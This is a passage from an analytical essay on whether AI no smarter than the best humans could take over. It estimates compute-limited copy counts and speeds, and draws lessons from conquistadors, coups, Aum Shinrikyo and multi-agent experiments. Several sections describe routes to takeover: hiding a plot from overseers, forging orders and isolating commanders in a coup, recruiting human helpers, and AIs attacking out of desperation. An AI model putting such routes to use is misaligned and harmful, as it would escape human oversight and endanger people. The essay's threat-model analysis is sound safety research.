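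How capable an AI must be to cause a catastrophe also depends on the world's defences. The same skill in biological warfare is less dangerous to a world that can detect a new disease early and produce vaccines quickly. The level of ability at which AI becomes dangerous therefore changes as defences change, and the best human experts could be above it at some times and below it at others.

The lower standard makes the AI's motive less clear, because ten million deaths would not obviously help an AI that wants control. Sotala suggests that the catastrophe might be a by-product. In a scenario he calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build AIs that are not yet very capable, and each AI fears that a stronger one will appear. They attack despite poor odds because waiting seems worse, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. An AI might also harm people while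 seeking only enough independence to protect itself from other AIs.

A failed takeover could also make later ones easier. Sotala suggests that a catastrophe would disrupt institutions and make it harder for countries to cooperate or plan ahead, so another AI that got out of control in the aftermath might do even more damage. If AI is no smarter than the best humans, this seems to be one of the more plausible routes from a major advantage to a decisive one, because the second AI would face weaker opponents and so would not have to be smarter than the first.

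### Which steps survive the cap

The arguments support a provisional sorting of the steps, which evidence from tests and history could change.

Steps that fail:

- Beating opponents who are alert, united and have AI they can trust. This step could still succeed if their AI has the same hidden aims as the attacker, or if they are divided.
- Winning over a particular person who has no reason to help.

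Steps that weaken:

- Hiding the plot, because overseers have a fair chance against AI at the human level and each extra copy is another chance of a slip.
- Inventing a decisive weapon, which becomes a large and slow project that may be impossible to hide. An AI with access to existing weapons could skip this step.
- Keeping power, unless people have already become dependent on AI or the AI has enough robots to replace them.

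Steps that survive:

- Choosing the moment, if Barak and Edelman are right that nobody can see far ahead. If the AI Futures Project is right that forecasters can still improve a lot, this step weakens too.
- Recruiting helpers when almost anyone will do.
- Causing a catastrophe without taking control, if one narrow skill is good enough to get past the defences of the time.

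## Estimates of how many copies could run, and how fast

Searching for software flaws, recruiting helpers and governing a conquered country would all take many copies, and the supply of chips limits how many can run. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million by dividing the available computing power by the amount one copy needs. The LessWrong post *Counting AGIs* uses the same method.

### Where several hundred million comes from

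The unit is the FLOP, one step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Let C be the FLOP that a developer spends on training a model, f the FLOP per second that one copy needs, and T the number of seconds in a year, about 3.15 × 10⁷. If the developer then spends as much computing power on running the model as it spent on training it, it can keep this many copies going for a year:

N = C / (f × T)

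In its footnotes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* puts training compute (C) at 10³⁰ operations and the compute needed to run one copy (f) at 10¹⁴ operations per second. That is enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so the number of copies that could run for a year (N) is about 3 × 10⁸. If training took only three months, the same chips could run 1.2 billion copies at once.

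Karnofsky's f is a tenth of the central estimate in Ajeya Cotra's report, and his C is about ten times what Cotra expected to be available in 2036. He chose values that fit AI arriving that early, and says Cotra's central values would give an even larger population. Still, N depends only on the ratio of C to f, so a tenfold error in either changes N tenfold, and nobody has yet built the system that f describes.

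### The cost of thinking at length

In September 2024, two years after Karnofsky's essay, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. This makes them better at hard problems but much more expensive to run. OpenAI's o3, an early example, cost about $3,000 per task at its high setting. If the first human-level AI cost that much, $1 billion would pay for only about 330,000 tasks, and critics say Karnofsky's huge population would then not appear.

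Longer reasoning affects both parts of the fraction. It raises f, and because it can partly replace training, a developer might reach human level with a smaller C.

One reply is that long reasoning and running many copies use the same computing power. A model that needs a day of reasoning to match an expert mathematician may need only a minute to write a competent email. So the developer might be able to run very few copies at expert level on the hardest problems, but a great many on routine work. That would suit an attacker that mostly needs routine labor, but not one that needs to invent a new weapon.

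The cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has also fallen, by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year depending on the level, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI. Epoch researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain used a lower figure, a factor of 5 to 10 a year, in a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) reports. Denain agreed with Ord that the newer training methods produce models that use more computing power per answer, but thought Ord underestimated how quickly that power gets cheaper.

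*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) finds a much slower fall. Adjusted for quality, the prices of 3,208 models fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens (words or fragments of words) as each token got cheaper. The estimated rate is fragile, since it changed by 0.49 log points when Zhu left out tests whose answers may have leaked into training data.

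These findings conflict less than they appear to. Buyers keep moving to models that think longer, so their bills can stay flat while last year's performance becomes much cheaper. The relevant performance level here is fixed at that of the best human experts. The first AI to reach it might exist in small numbers, but if its running costs then fell fivefold a year, chips that ran 100,000 copies could run 2.5 million within two years. Inference costs therefore seem to me likely to delay a large population of copies rather than prevent one.

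### The sum with 2026 figures

The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-5 is a convenient stand-in for estimating f. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. At 35 tokens a second, a typical speed for leading models in spring 2026, f is 3.5 × 10¹² to 2.1 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. The formula then gives 760,000 to 4.5 million copies running for a year.

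That is roughly a hundredth of Karnofsky's figure, mainly because his training run is 2,000 times larger. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for leading models grows fivefold a year, and at that rate runs would reach 10³⁰ FLOP in a little under five years. The new estimate is probably somewhat too high, because chips tend to be less efficient at running a model than at training one, and because the estimate leaves out the computing power a copy uses to read.

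A developer could use more chips than those from one training run, and several estimates start from larger stocks of hardware. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, a leading open model. At 35 tokens a second per copy, that is enough for between 14 million and 570 million copies.

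The range is wide because the number of copies depends on how much text each one has to keep in context. To produce a token, the chips must read the model's weights from memory, about 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6. Hundreds of copies can share one reading, so running many together takes far less chip time per copy than running one alone. But the chips must also read a separate record of each copy's context, which other copies can't share. With 8,000 tokens of context per copy, the chips could serve 570 million copies. With 25,000, which is typical of programming agents, they could serve about 170 million, and with 128,000 only 14 million. Copies that had to remember a long conspiracy would need long contexts, so fewer of them could run.

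*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component, to estimate how many AI chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027. Multiplying by the number of agents each chip can run gives tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. Running nonstop, the agents on the most capable models would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Slow construction of data centres could delay reaching these numbers.

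Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run agents rose 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while computing power rose only 2.6 times. Newer chips suit agents much better. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 simultaneous agents per GB300 chip, against 1.4 on the older H200. According to NVIDIA, the benchmark replays recorded programming sessions and counts how many a system can handle at an acceptable speed. At the reported 61,400 agents per megawatt, a one-gigawatt site full of these chips could run about 61 million agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Amodei's 50 million geniuses would therefore fit in one such data centre if each needed no more power than one of these agents.

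An earlier forecast was closer to the new estimate than Karnofsky's was. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt extrapolated trends in language models and estimated that the developer of a leading model in 2030 could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of human work, with a range of 0.4 to 10 million years.

| Estimate | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|
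| *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* | One training run of 10³⁰ FLOP | About 300 million copies for a year |
| Steinhardt | The training compute of one developer in 2030 | 1.8 million years of human work |
| Karnofsky's formula with 2026 figures | One training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.76 to 4.5 million copies for a year |
| Epoch AI | All Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 | 14 to 570 million copies at once |
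| Li and Bye | AI chips made from 2025 through 2027 | Tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once, or 1.9 billion on a cheaper model |

### How much work is one copy worth?

A running copy is not the same as a worker, and converting one into the other adds more uncertainty than counting the chips. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 0.8 to 1.4 million H100 chips, a range of less than a factor of two. It then tried several ways to turn the share that runs models into human workers:

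- People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a human one, OpenAI could deploy 80 million workers.
- In tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour. This gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers.
- If a worker needs as much computing power as a human brain, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the answer is only about 100,000.

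Estimates for the same chips thus differ by a factor of 800. Epoch AI settled on a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The method based on METR's tests seems the most relevant because it measures finished work, but it covers only software tasks that the model can do.

Price also limits how many copies could run. In spring 2026, a million output tokens cost $4 from Kimi K2.6 and $30 from GPT-5.5. A copy that wrote 35 tokens a second all year would therefore cost about $4,400 or $33,000, not counting the tokens it read. Reading can be a large part of the cost. *Compute as People*, by caseymilkweed, quotes experiments in which agents read about 58 tokens for each one they wrote, and an eight-hour run cost $123, compared with $1,855 for a human expert. At that rate, a copy that ran nonstop would cost about $135,000 a year. A rogue AI with $10 million could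 then run 74 copies for a year, or about 2,300 if it paid only Kimi K2.6's output price, enough for a serious criminal gang but not an army.

These estimates do not measure how reliable the copies would be. Epoch AI warns that the 7 million AI workers in its estimate could not replace 7 million employees, because AI still cannot do many of their tasks. The estimates also do not depend on whether the copies would cooperate with each other, since the totals would be the same if every copy did exactly what its user wanted.

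The estimates also don't account for who controls the hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's total at about 20 million H100-equivalents, spread among many owners, so a misaligned model at one company would start with only a fraction of it. Most of those chips are also already in use. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. Running millions of rebel copies would take chips away from paying customers, who would probably report the loss of service.

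### How fast one copy works

The evidence that AI has a large advantage over people in serial speed is mixed.

In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 produced about 30 to 35 tokens a second, Claude Opus 4.7 about 40 to 45, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 50 to 60. A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces about 8 tokens a second, so the models were roughly four to seven times as fast. Steinhardt had predicted five times human speed for 2030, with a range from half to 20 times. But the models also use more tokens than a person for the same work. If GPT-5 needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work, then at 35 tokens a second it takes between 48 minutes and eight hours.

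*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (01.me, 2026) assumes that an agent writing code and documents produces 10 to 100 times as much as a person. It predicts no such advantage when agents click through ordinary desktop software, where they need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps to finish a task. So Amodei's figure of 10 to 100 times human speed may already hold for some kinds of work, but in others the copies are no faster than people.

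Developers can make each copy run faster by having fewer copies share the chips, but this reduces total output. Steinhardt thought that paying five times as much per FLOP could raise the speed of his 2030 model to 125 times a person's.

Amdahl's law limits the gain from faster thinking just as it limits the gain from extra workers. If thinking takes up a share p of the original time and becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

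S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If thinking takes up 90% of a project's time and becomes 100 times faster, the whole project goes about 9 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would make it only 10 times faster.

A programming task might take a person 100 hours, with 95 spent reading, planning and writing code and 5 spent waiting for the program to compile and run its tests. An AI working at 100 times human speed would do the 95 hours of work in 57 minutes but would still wait 5 hours for the program. In a laboratory project, thinking might take only 30% of the time, with the rest spent growing cells, running instruments and waiting for deliveries, so the same speedup would save a much smaller share of the total. These shares are invented, but the contrast does not depend on their exact values.

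| Project | Share spent thinking | Gain if thinking is 5 times faster | Gain if it is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 95% | 4.2 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| Laboratory | 30% | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |

A year in the laboratory would become about eight and a half months. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise expects the physical parts of research to advance less than the digital parts by 2030, but says this will give people strong reasons to remove the bottlenecks. Fast thinkers could shorten the wait by choosing experiments more carefully or running many side by side, and an attacker preparing a weapon could skip the safety trials that slow down medicine. Still, faster thinking speeds up a plan that depends on laboratory work far less than one carried out over a computer network.

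### How much a crowd adds to research

A second researcher on the same problem often repeats what the first has done. To account for this duplication, economists assume that output grows as N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ is usually between 0 and 1. Doubling the researchers doubles the output if λ = 1, but if λ = 0.5, a million copies of an AI produce only a thousand times as much as one copy.

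Estimates of λ vary widely. Samuel Kortum (1993) cited studies in which the response of patents to research spending implied values from about 0.1 to 0.6. Patents are a crude measure of ideas, since a company may patent a trivial change and keep an important one secret. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) assumes no crowding in its main results and checks them with λ = 0.75. A million researchers would produce about 4 times as much as one researcher if λ is 0.1, about 4,000 times as much if it is 0.6, and about 32,000 times as much if it is 0.75.

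It is hard to say which value would suit copies of an AI. People duplicate each other's work partly because rival laboratories race in secret for the same discovery, whereas a single owner could give each copy a different problem. But copies with the same weights tend to have the same ideas, which would make crowding worse. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that many agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains. Crowding should matter much less outside research, for example when each copy attacks a different company's servers.

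When crowding is severe, making copies faster raises output more than adding copies does. With λ = 0.5, running a hundred times as many copies produces ten times as much, while making the copies think a hundred times faster could produce up to a hundred times as much if nothing else slowed them down. An AI with a fixed supply of chips might therefore do better to run fewer, faster copies.

How much the copies would speed up AI research depends heavily on these assumptions. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies have around 10,000 staff. Adding a million copies at human speed would make that workforce about a hundred times larger, and if research speed grows with the square root of the workforce (λ = 0.5), research would go about ten times as fast. But the copies would run on the same chips that researchers need for experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from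 AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that experiments are the bottleneck, so a company should run no copies of an AI whose ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher.

That would seriously weaken the argument from numbers, because under the human-level cap the copies' ideas are never better than those of the best humans. But this holds only if copies contribute nothing but ideas. They can also write the code for an experiment, find errors before it wastes a week of computing time, and make existing programs use less computing power. OpenAI's researchers evidently find agents worth the computing power they use. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, was recently doubling about every month.

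## Historical cases of small groups that took power

A few small groups have taken over large states, even though their members had the same kind of brain as the people they defeated. Seizing a great deal of power therefore does not require a better kind of mind. AI no smarter than the best humans might share some of these groups' advantages but would lack others.

### Three conquests

In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, uses three examples to argue that small forces have sometimes beaten states thousands of times their size. He thinks the view he calls the China argument therefore misunderstands conquest. That view holds that an AI would have to be vastly more capable than the most powerful human to take over the world, because China is far more capable than any single person and still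 cannot do it.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. He entered the capital, Tenochtitlán, as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a while. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. An uprising drove him out of the capital in 1520, but in May 1521 he attacked it with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, and won. The conquest took a little over two years.

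Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He captured the emperor in an ambush at a supposedly peaceful meeting, gave orders through him for some months, then killed him and installed puppet rulers. Rebellions continued until 1572, so complete control took 40 years. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. He never tried to conquer the empires behind the ports.

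Kokotajlo says the three men had better technology, but doubts that it was enough. He argues that if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. He guesses, as a non-expert, that the three men were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience to draw on. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been taking African ports for a century, while their opponents had never met such an enemy.

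No AI has experience of conquest. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this, but an AI no smarter than the best humans wouldn't have that advantage. It could read every account of past conquests, but the people defending against it could read them too.

The conquistadors also fought each other. Pizarro's men fought a civil war while conquering Peru, and rivals at home eventually had Afonso demoted. So a takeover may not need the near-perfect coordination that Karnofsky assumes. Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors must have been united in the ways that mattered, but he doesn't say what those were, and he only partly explains why no local ruler played them off against each other.

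### Disease, technology and allies

The main objection to the essay came from a commenter, Matthew Barnett, who argued that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. He relied on books such as Alfred Crosby's *The Columbian Exchange* and Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and two surviving sons then fought the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In Africa, where people were immune to the same diseases as Europeans, most conquest did not happen until the late 19th century.

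Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had no help from disease. He added that even if disease had killed 90% of the population, a force that seemed to beat an opponent 10,000 times its size would still have beaten one 1,000 times its size. Barnett answered that so many deaths also break down a society's chain of command and leave the survivors ill, hungry and looking for someone to blame.

The timing of smallpox supports Barnett's view in Peru but Kokotajlo's in Mexico, where, by his reading, Cortés had already held the emperor hostage and found his most important allies before the disease struck. Kokotajlo first added a caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos", then withdrew it after reading three history books. He says in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his reading did not change his overall opinion.

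Kokotajlo describes the technological advantage as modest, but a second and seemingly more damaging objection is that it was huge in the Americas. A military historian quoted in the comments puts Native American armies thousands of years behind Old World ones. The historian thinks horses, steel or disciplined formations would each probably have been enough, and that a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the ocean. The gap was much smaller in the Indian Ocean, where some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. But the same historian calls Portuguese warships "functionally unbeatable" there, and Afonso took only ports. So the two conquests of whole empires may have depended on a huge technological lead.

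This matters because a capped AI would emerge in a society that already has the same technology. Kokotajlo suggests that better software for drones, missile defence and hacking might be enough. Such software might give an AI an advantage like Afonso's, but hardly one like Pizarro's.

There is less dispute about the role of local allies. In the final attack on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had at least 80 local warriors for every Spaniard. Many of them resented Aztec rule and saw a chance to end it. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI takeover might look more like a war between two groups of humans, one with AI advisers that end up in charge, than a war between humans and robots.

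It is hard to know how much of this was cunning, because the winners wrote much of the record. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, points out that Spanish letters and memoirs present the conquest as a just war. Writers who wanted rewards from their king also had reason to make their own decisions look clever.

All three commanders gained from claiming to represent a powerful state that would soon send more troops, because people choosing a side want to know who is going to win. Cortés was bluffing, since the Spanish troops on their way had orders to arrest him.

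### Coups and the expectation of success

The political scientist Naunihal Singh built a theory of coups on this point in *Seizing Power* (2014). To learn why about half of coups fail, he collected data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and spent 300 hours interviewing participants.

The historian Danny Orbach describes two older views of what decides a coup in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017). One treats a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, and the other as a kind of election, which the more popular side wins. Singh treats it as a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that in such a game, everyone has an incentive to do what they expect others to do.

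Suppose ten commanders all want to be on the winning side, and a coup succeeds if six of them join. If each expects the others to stay loyal, nobody joins and the coup fails, but if each expects the others to join, all ten do and it succeeds. The commanders have the same troops and opinions in both cases, and only their expectations differ.

Officers in Ghana told Singh that their political beliefs had little effect on which side they chose. They wanted to be on the winning side and to avoid wasting their soldiers' lives. This explains why plotters usually try to seize the main broadcaster, and why Singh thinks they should use it to announce that they have already won rather than explain their cause. It also explains why coups led by senior generals succeed more often, since other officers expect people to follow a general.

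Singh's best example for an actor without soldiers is the Soviet coup of August 1991. The plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, who spread the message that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting. The plotters came to doubt that soldiers would obey them, called off their attack on the parliament, and soon lost.

An AI that controlled phones, messaging and news could cut commanders off from each other, forge orders, or tell each commander that the rest had already changed sides. If Singh is right, officers might even go along with a side they disliked. But Yeltsin used communications to stop a takeover, so he only needed soldiers to do nothing. An AI trying to take power would need soldiers to occupy buildings and arrest people, and to keep obeying after they had met and compared what they had been told.

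Some coups failed even though the plotters reached the airwaves. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* describes how Turkish plotters took over a newspaper, the state broadcaster and CNN Türk in 2016. But President Erdoğan appeared on CNN Türk before they shut it down, and crowds surrounded the tanks. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, Singh said the plotters' announcement lacked credibility because a newsreader read it and nobody knew who was behind it. An AI would have the same problem unless it recruited a well-known general or impersonated one convincingly.

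Orbach thinks it is nearly impossible to silence every communication channel in a modern country. An AI that had broken into the phone networks might block more communication than the Turkish plotters did, but people would still have radios and could drive to the next base. In the revised edition of *Coup d'État*, Edward Luttwak agrees that seizing "the radio station" now achieves little. He describes a coup as a form of politics that uses "guns as an aid to persuasion", so an AI without guns would have to persuade someone who had them.

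Orbach also argues that ideology limits what people will believe about each other. In July 1944, German officers plotting against Hitler assured their colleagues that the whole army had joined them. Once the radio announced that Hitler was alive, the claim no longer sounded credible, because everyone assumed that soldiers would not turn against him. In Japan in 1936, some generals leaned towards a revolt until the emperor ordered them to crush it. Officers today might likewise find it hard to believe that their colleagues had sided with a machine, so the AI's best option would be to hide behind a human leader.

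### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, seems to have had much of what a small group would need to kill on a large scale. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, several trained scientists, and millions of dollars to spend on weapons. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to bring on the end of the world. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study of the cult's weapons programmes published by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders, some of them on death row.

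Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed completely. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult made an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that it hoped contained botulinum toxin and sprayed large amounts of it from trucks, apparently without harming anyone. One member fell into a tank of it, nearly drowned, and showed no signs of illness. Its chemical programme was more effective. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that nerve gas attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill. This was still far short of what the cult's leader, Asahara, wanted.

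The study's second edition, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), finds that the cult had plenty of money and little trouble getting information or materials, but lacked people who were both suitable and trusted. To keep the work secret, it gave the main jobs to its inner circle. The head of the biological programme was a virologist with little practical experience of the bacteria he was supposed to grow, and he kept the job despite his failures because he ranked high in the cult. Secrecy also made it hard to get a second opinion, so the members never agreed on why the attacks had failed. The police were remarkably slow to act, but fear of a raid still made the cult dismantle its equipment more than once.

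Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who studied the cult's nuclear and chemical projects, put more of the blame on fantastical thinking, ideology and a capricious leader.

More copies of the same scientists probably would not have helped the cult much with the biology. A hundred copies of its virologist would all have lacked the same practical experience and would have been poor judges of each other's mistakes. They could have made more attempts at once, which would have helped somewhat, because the cult did improve through trial and error. One of its doctors believed it was only a few years from mass-producing nerve gas. But every attempt needed a laboratory and someone to work in it, and more laboratories would have risked drawing attention, since neighbours had already complained about the smell from one building.

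Copies of an AI that matched the best experts in every field would be more useful than copies of Aum's scientists. The cult had to choose between secrecy and skill because most experts were not members, whereas an AI with loyal copies would have both. Richard Danzig, who led the study, said at its launch that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". An AI without hands would have to teach that feel to human helpers through written or spoken instructions, and trials with novices are a better test of whether this works than the history of one cult. Bleek adds that the biological programme had so many weaknesses that fixing one would only have exposed the next.

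### The limits of analogy

Kokotajlo chose his three conquerors because they succeeded. If a hundred expeditions each had a 3% chance, about three would succeed, and their stories might look just as impressive. He replies that three such conquests by people from the same small region, within a few decades, are unlikely to be luck, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of cherry-picking, but he found Afonso by looking for a third success. The cases show that a small force can win, but a search for small expeditions that failed would give a better idea of how often that happens.

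Singh's data are better in this respect because they include failed coups, but Orbach points out that they start only in 1950 and that seven of the eight coups Singh studied in depth happened in Ghana. Plots that collapsed before anyone acted would not count as attempts. Aum is a single, unusually strange case.

None of these groups took over the world. Cortés and Pizarro attacked empires whose rulers had no experience of European conquest. The leaders of a coup take over one country and inherit its army, police and tax offices. An AI that wanted to disempower humanity would have to deal with many governments, several of them with nuclear weapons, and once it openly attacked one, the others would hear about it within hours.

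All of these conquests and coups also depended on human followers. The Aztecs' enemies joined foreigners whose intentions they badly misjudged, and people might make the same mistake about an AI. But those foreigners were human and wanted things their allies could understand, such as gold and land. People might be slower to trust a machine, though they might not realise they were working for one. Every ruler in history has also had soldiers who could desert, so the past is a poor guide to what an AI could do once it had enough robots.

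## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers can test groups made up of copies of a single agent, which no conqueror or coup leader ever had, by running many instances of an AI model on the same task. The results mostly support the earlier argument that adding agents helps when the work can be divided and the answers are easy to check.

### Many attempts at one problem

In the simplest kind of group, the copies never communicate. Each one tries the problem alone, and one success is enough. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this method, called repeated sampling, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. One test used real faults in software from the code-sharing site GitHub. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Five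 attempts by the DeepSeek model also fixed more faults than one attempt by the stronger GPT-4o, at less than a third of the price.

The search formula implies that 25 attempts would have fixed about 99% of the faults if all had been equally hard. Some were evidently far harder for this model than others. On competition programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models solved none however many attempts they made, much as Vinge suggested that a dog's mind would not reach human insight however fast it ran.

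These gains rely on an automatic check, such as a program's own tests. Without one, somebody has to choose among the answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct found the right answer at least once for 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems in 100 attempts, and for 98.44% in 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick out the right answers by majority vote and by having a second model score them, but neither method was reliable. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems answered correctly from 40.50% to 41.41% with one method, and by less with the other.

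Letting the copies discuss their answers doesn't seem to solve this. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had teams of up to 30 copies answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own twice. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 copies ended up with the equivalent of about 1.2 different answers. On calculation problems they ended up with about 1.8, compared with about 6 when each copy reread only its own answer. Rereading alone raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and accuracy with discussion was within 3 points of accuracy with rereading alone. Teams that mixed different models kept more variety. Most of the models were small, so these results may overstate the problem for the best current ones.

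Discussion can even make agents less accurate. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 study of teams whose agents all run on the same model, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B on logical reasoning fell by 27.45% as the team grew from one agent to eight.

Groups of agents are better suited to searching for security flaws. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source projects. The copies shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Copies that worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

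Per token, the team found about three times as many flaws as the independent copies did. But roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core code, and the independent copies were only allowed to search the core code. Within the core code, the two methods did about equally well per token. Cooperation seems to have helped mainly because the copies could choose where to look, which an attacker could also do.

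### Teams that divide the work

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the members worked separately and a program combined their results. In the second, they reported to a coordinating agent. In the third, they debated as equals, and the fourth used both a coordinator and debate. The study covered 260 combinations of model, arrangement and type of task, and each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent.

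The results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. The agents could work in parallel, with one studying news about regulation while another read company filings. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To make a wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, laid out the stone and crafted it. A team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check the inventory unnecessarily and a third do the crafting, and it used much of its budget on messages. Across all six types of task, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average.

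Using a team also tended to stop improving results once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. But a takeover would be too large for one agent, unlike these tasks, so the finding may not mean that copies of an expert-level AI would gain little from teamwork.

Kim and colleagues built on an earlier classification that sorts 14 ways agent teams fail into three groups: faults in how people specify the task or the agents' roles, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 failed runs and found that many failures began after the agents first saw each other's answers, and that first-round mistakes were not the main problem. The agents agreed too early, ignored dissent, or dropped a right answer that only a minority had given.

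Anthropic found the same weakness in groups of four copies of a model that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each copy also knew something the others didn't. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36% of the time. A single copy with all the facts was almost always right. Copies plotting from inside many different companies would also each know things the others didn't.

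### Do the limits on team size still hold?

Kim and colleagues tested teams of at most nine agents and suspected that communication overhead would hold back larger ones. However, each team shared an average of only 4,800 tokens per attempt, which a model writing 35 tokens a second would use up in a little over two minutes. That left few tokens for the agents to communicate with each other.

In the largest experiment of 2026, Zhan, Song and colleagues (*Agensh*) gave teams of GPT-5.6 Sol copies six hours to rebuild large programs, such as the video converter FFmpeg, without the internet or the original source code. The copies could always check their work by running the original program and comparing its output with that of their own version. No agent was in charge, and every copy had the same instructions apart from its name. Each copy announced on a shared board which part it would build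 and merged its work into a common version.

Across five programs, the results passed an average of 19.31% of hidden tests with one agent, 20.68% with 8, 26.52% with 32 and 28.78% with 128. For the document converter pandoc, the share rose from 33.89% with one agent to 50.94% with 128 and 55.06% with 1,024. So a limit of nine agents, or even a hundred, no longer holds for work that is easy to divide and check.

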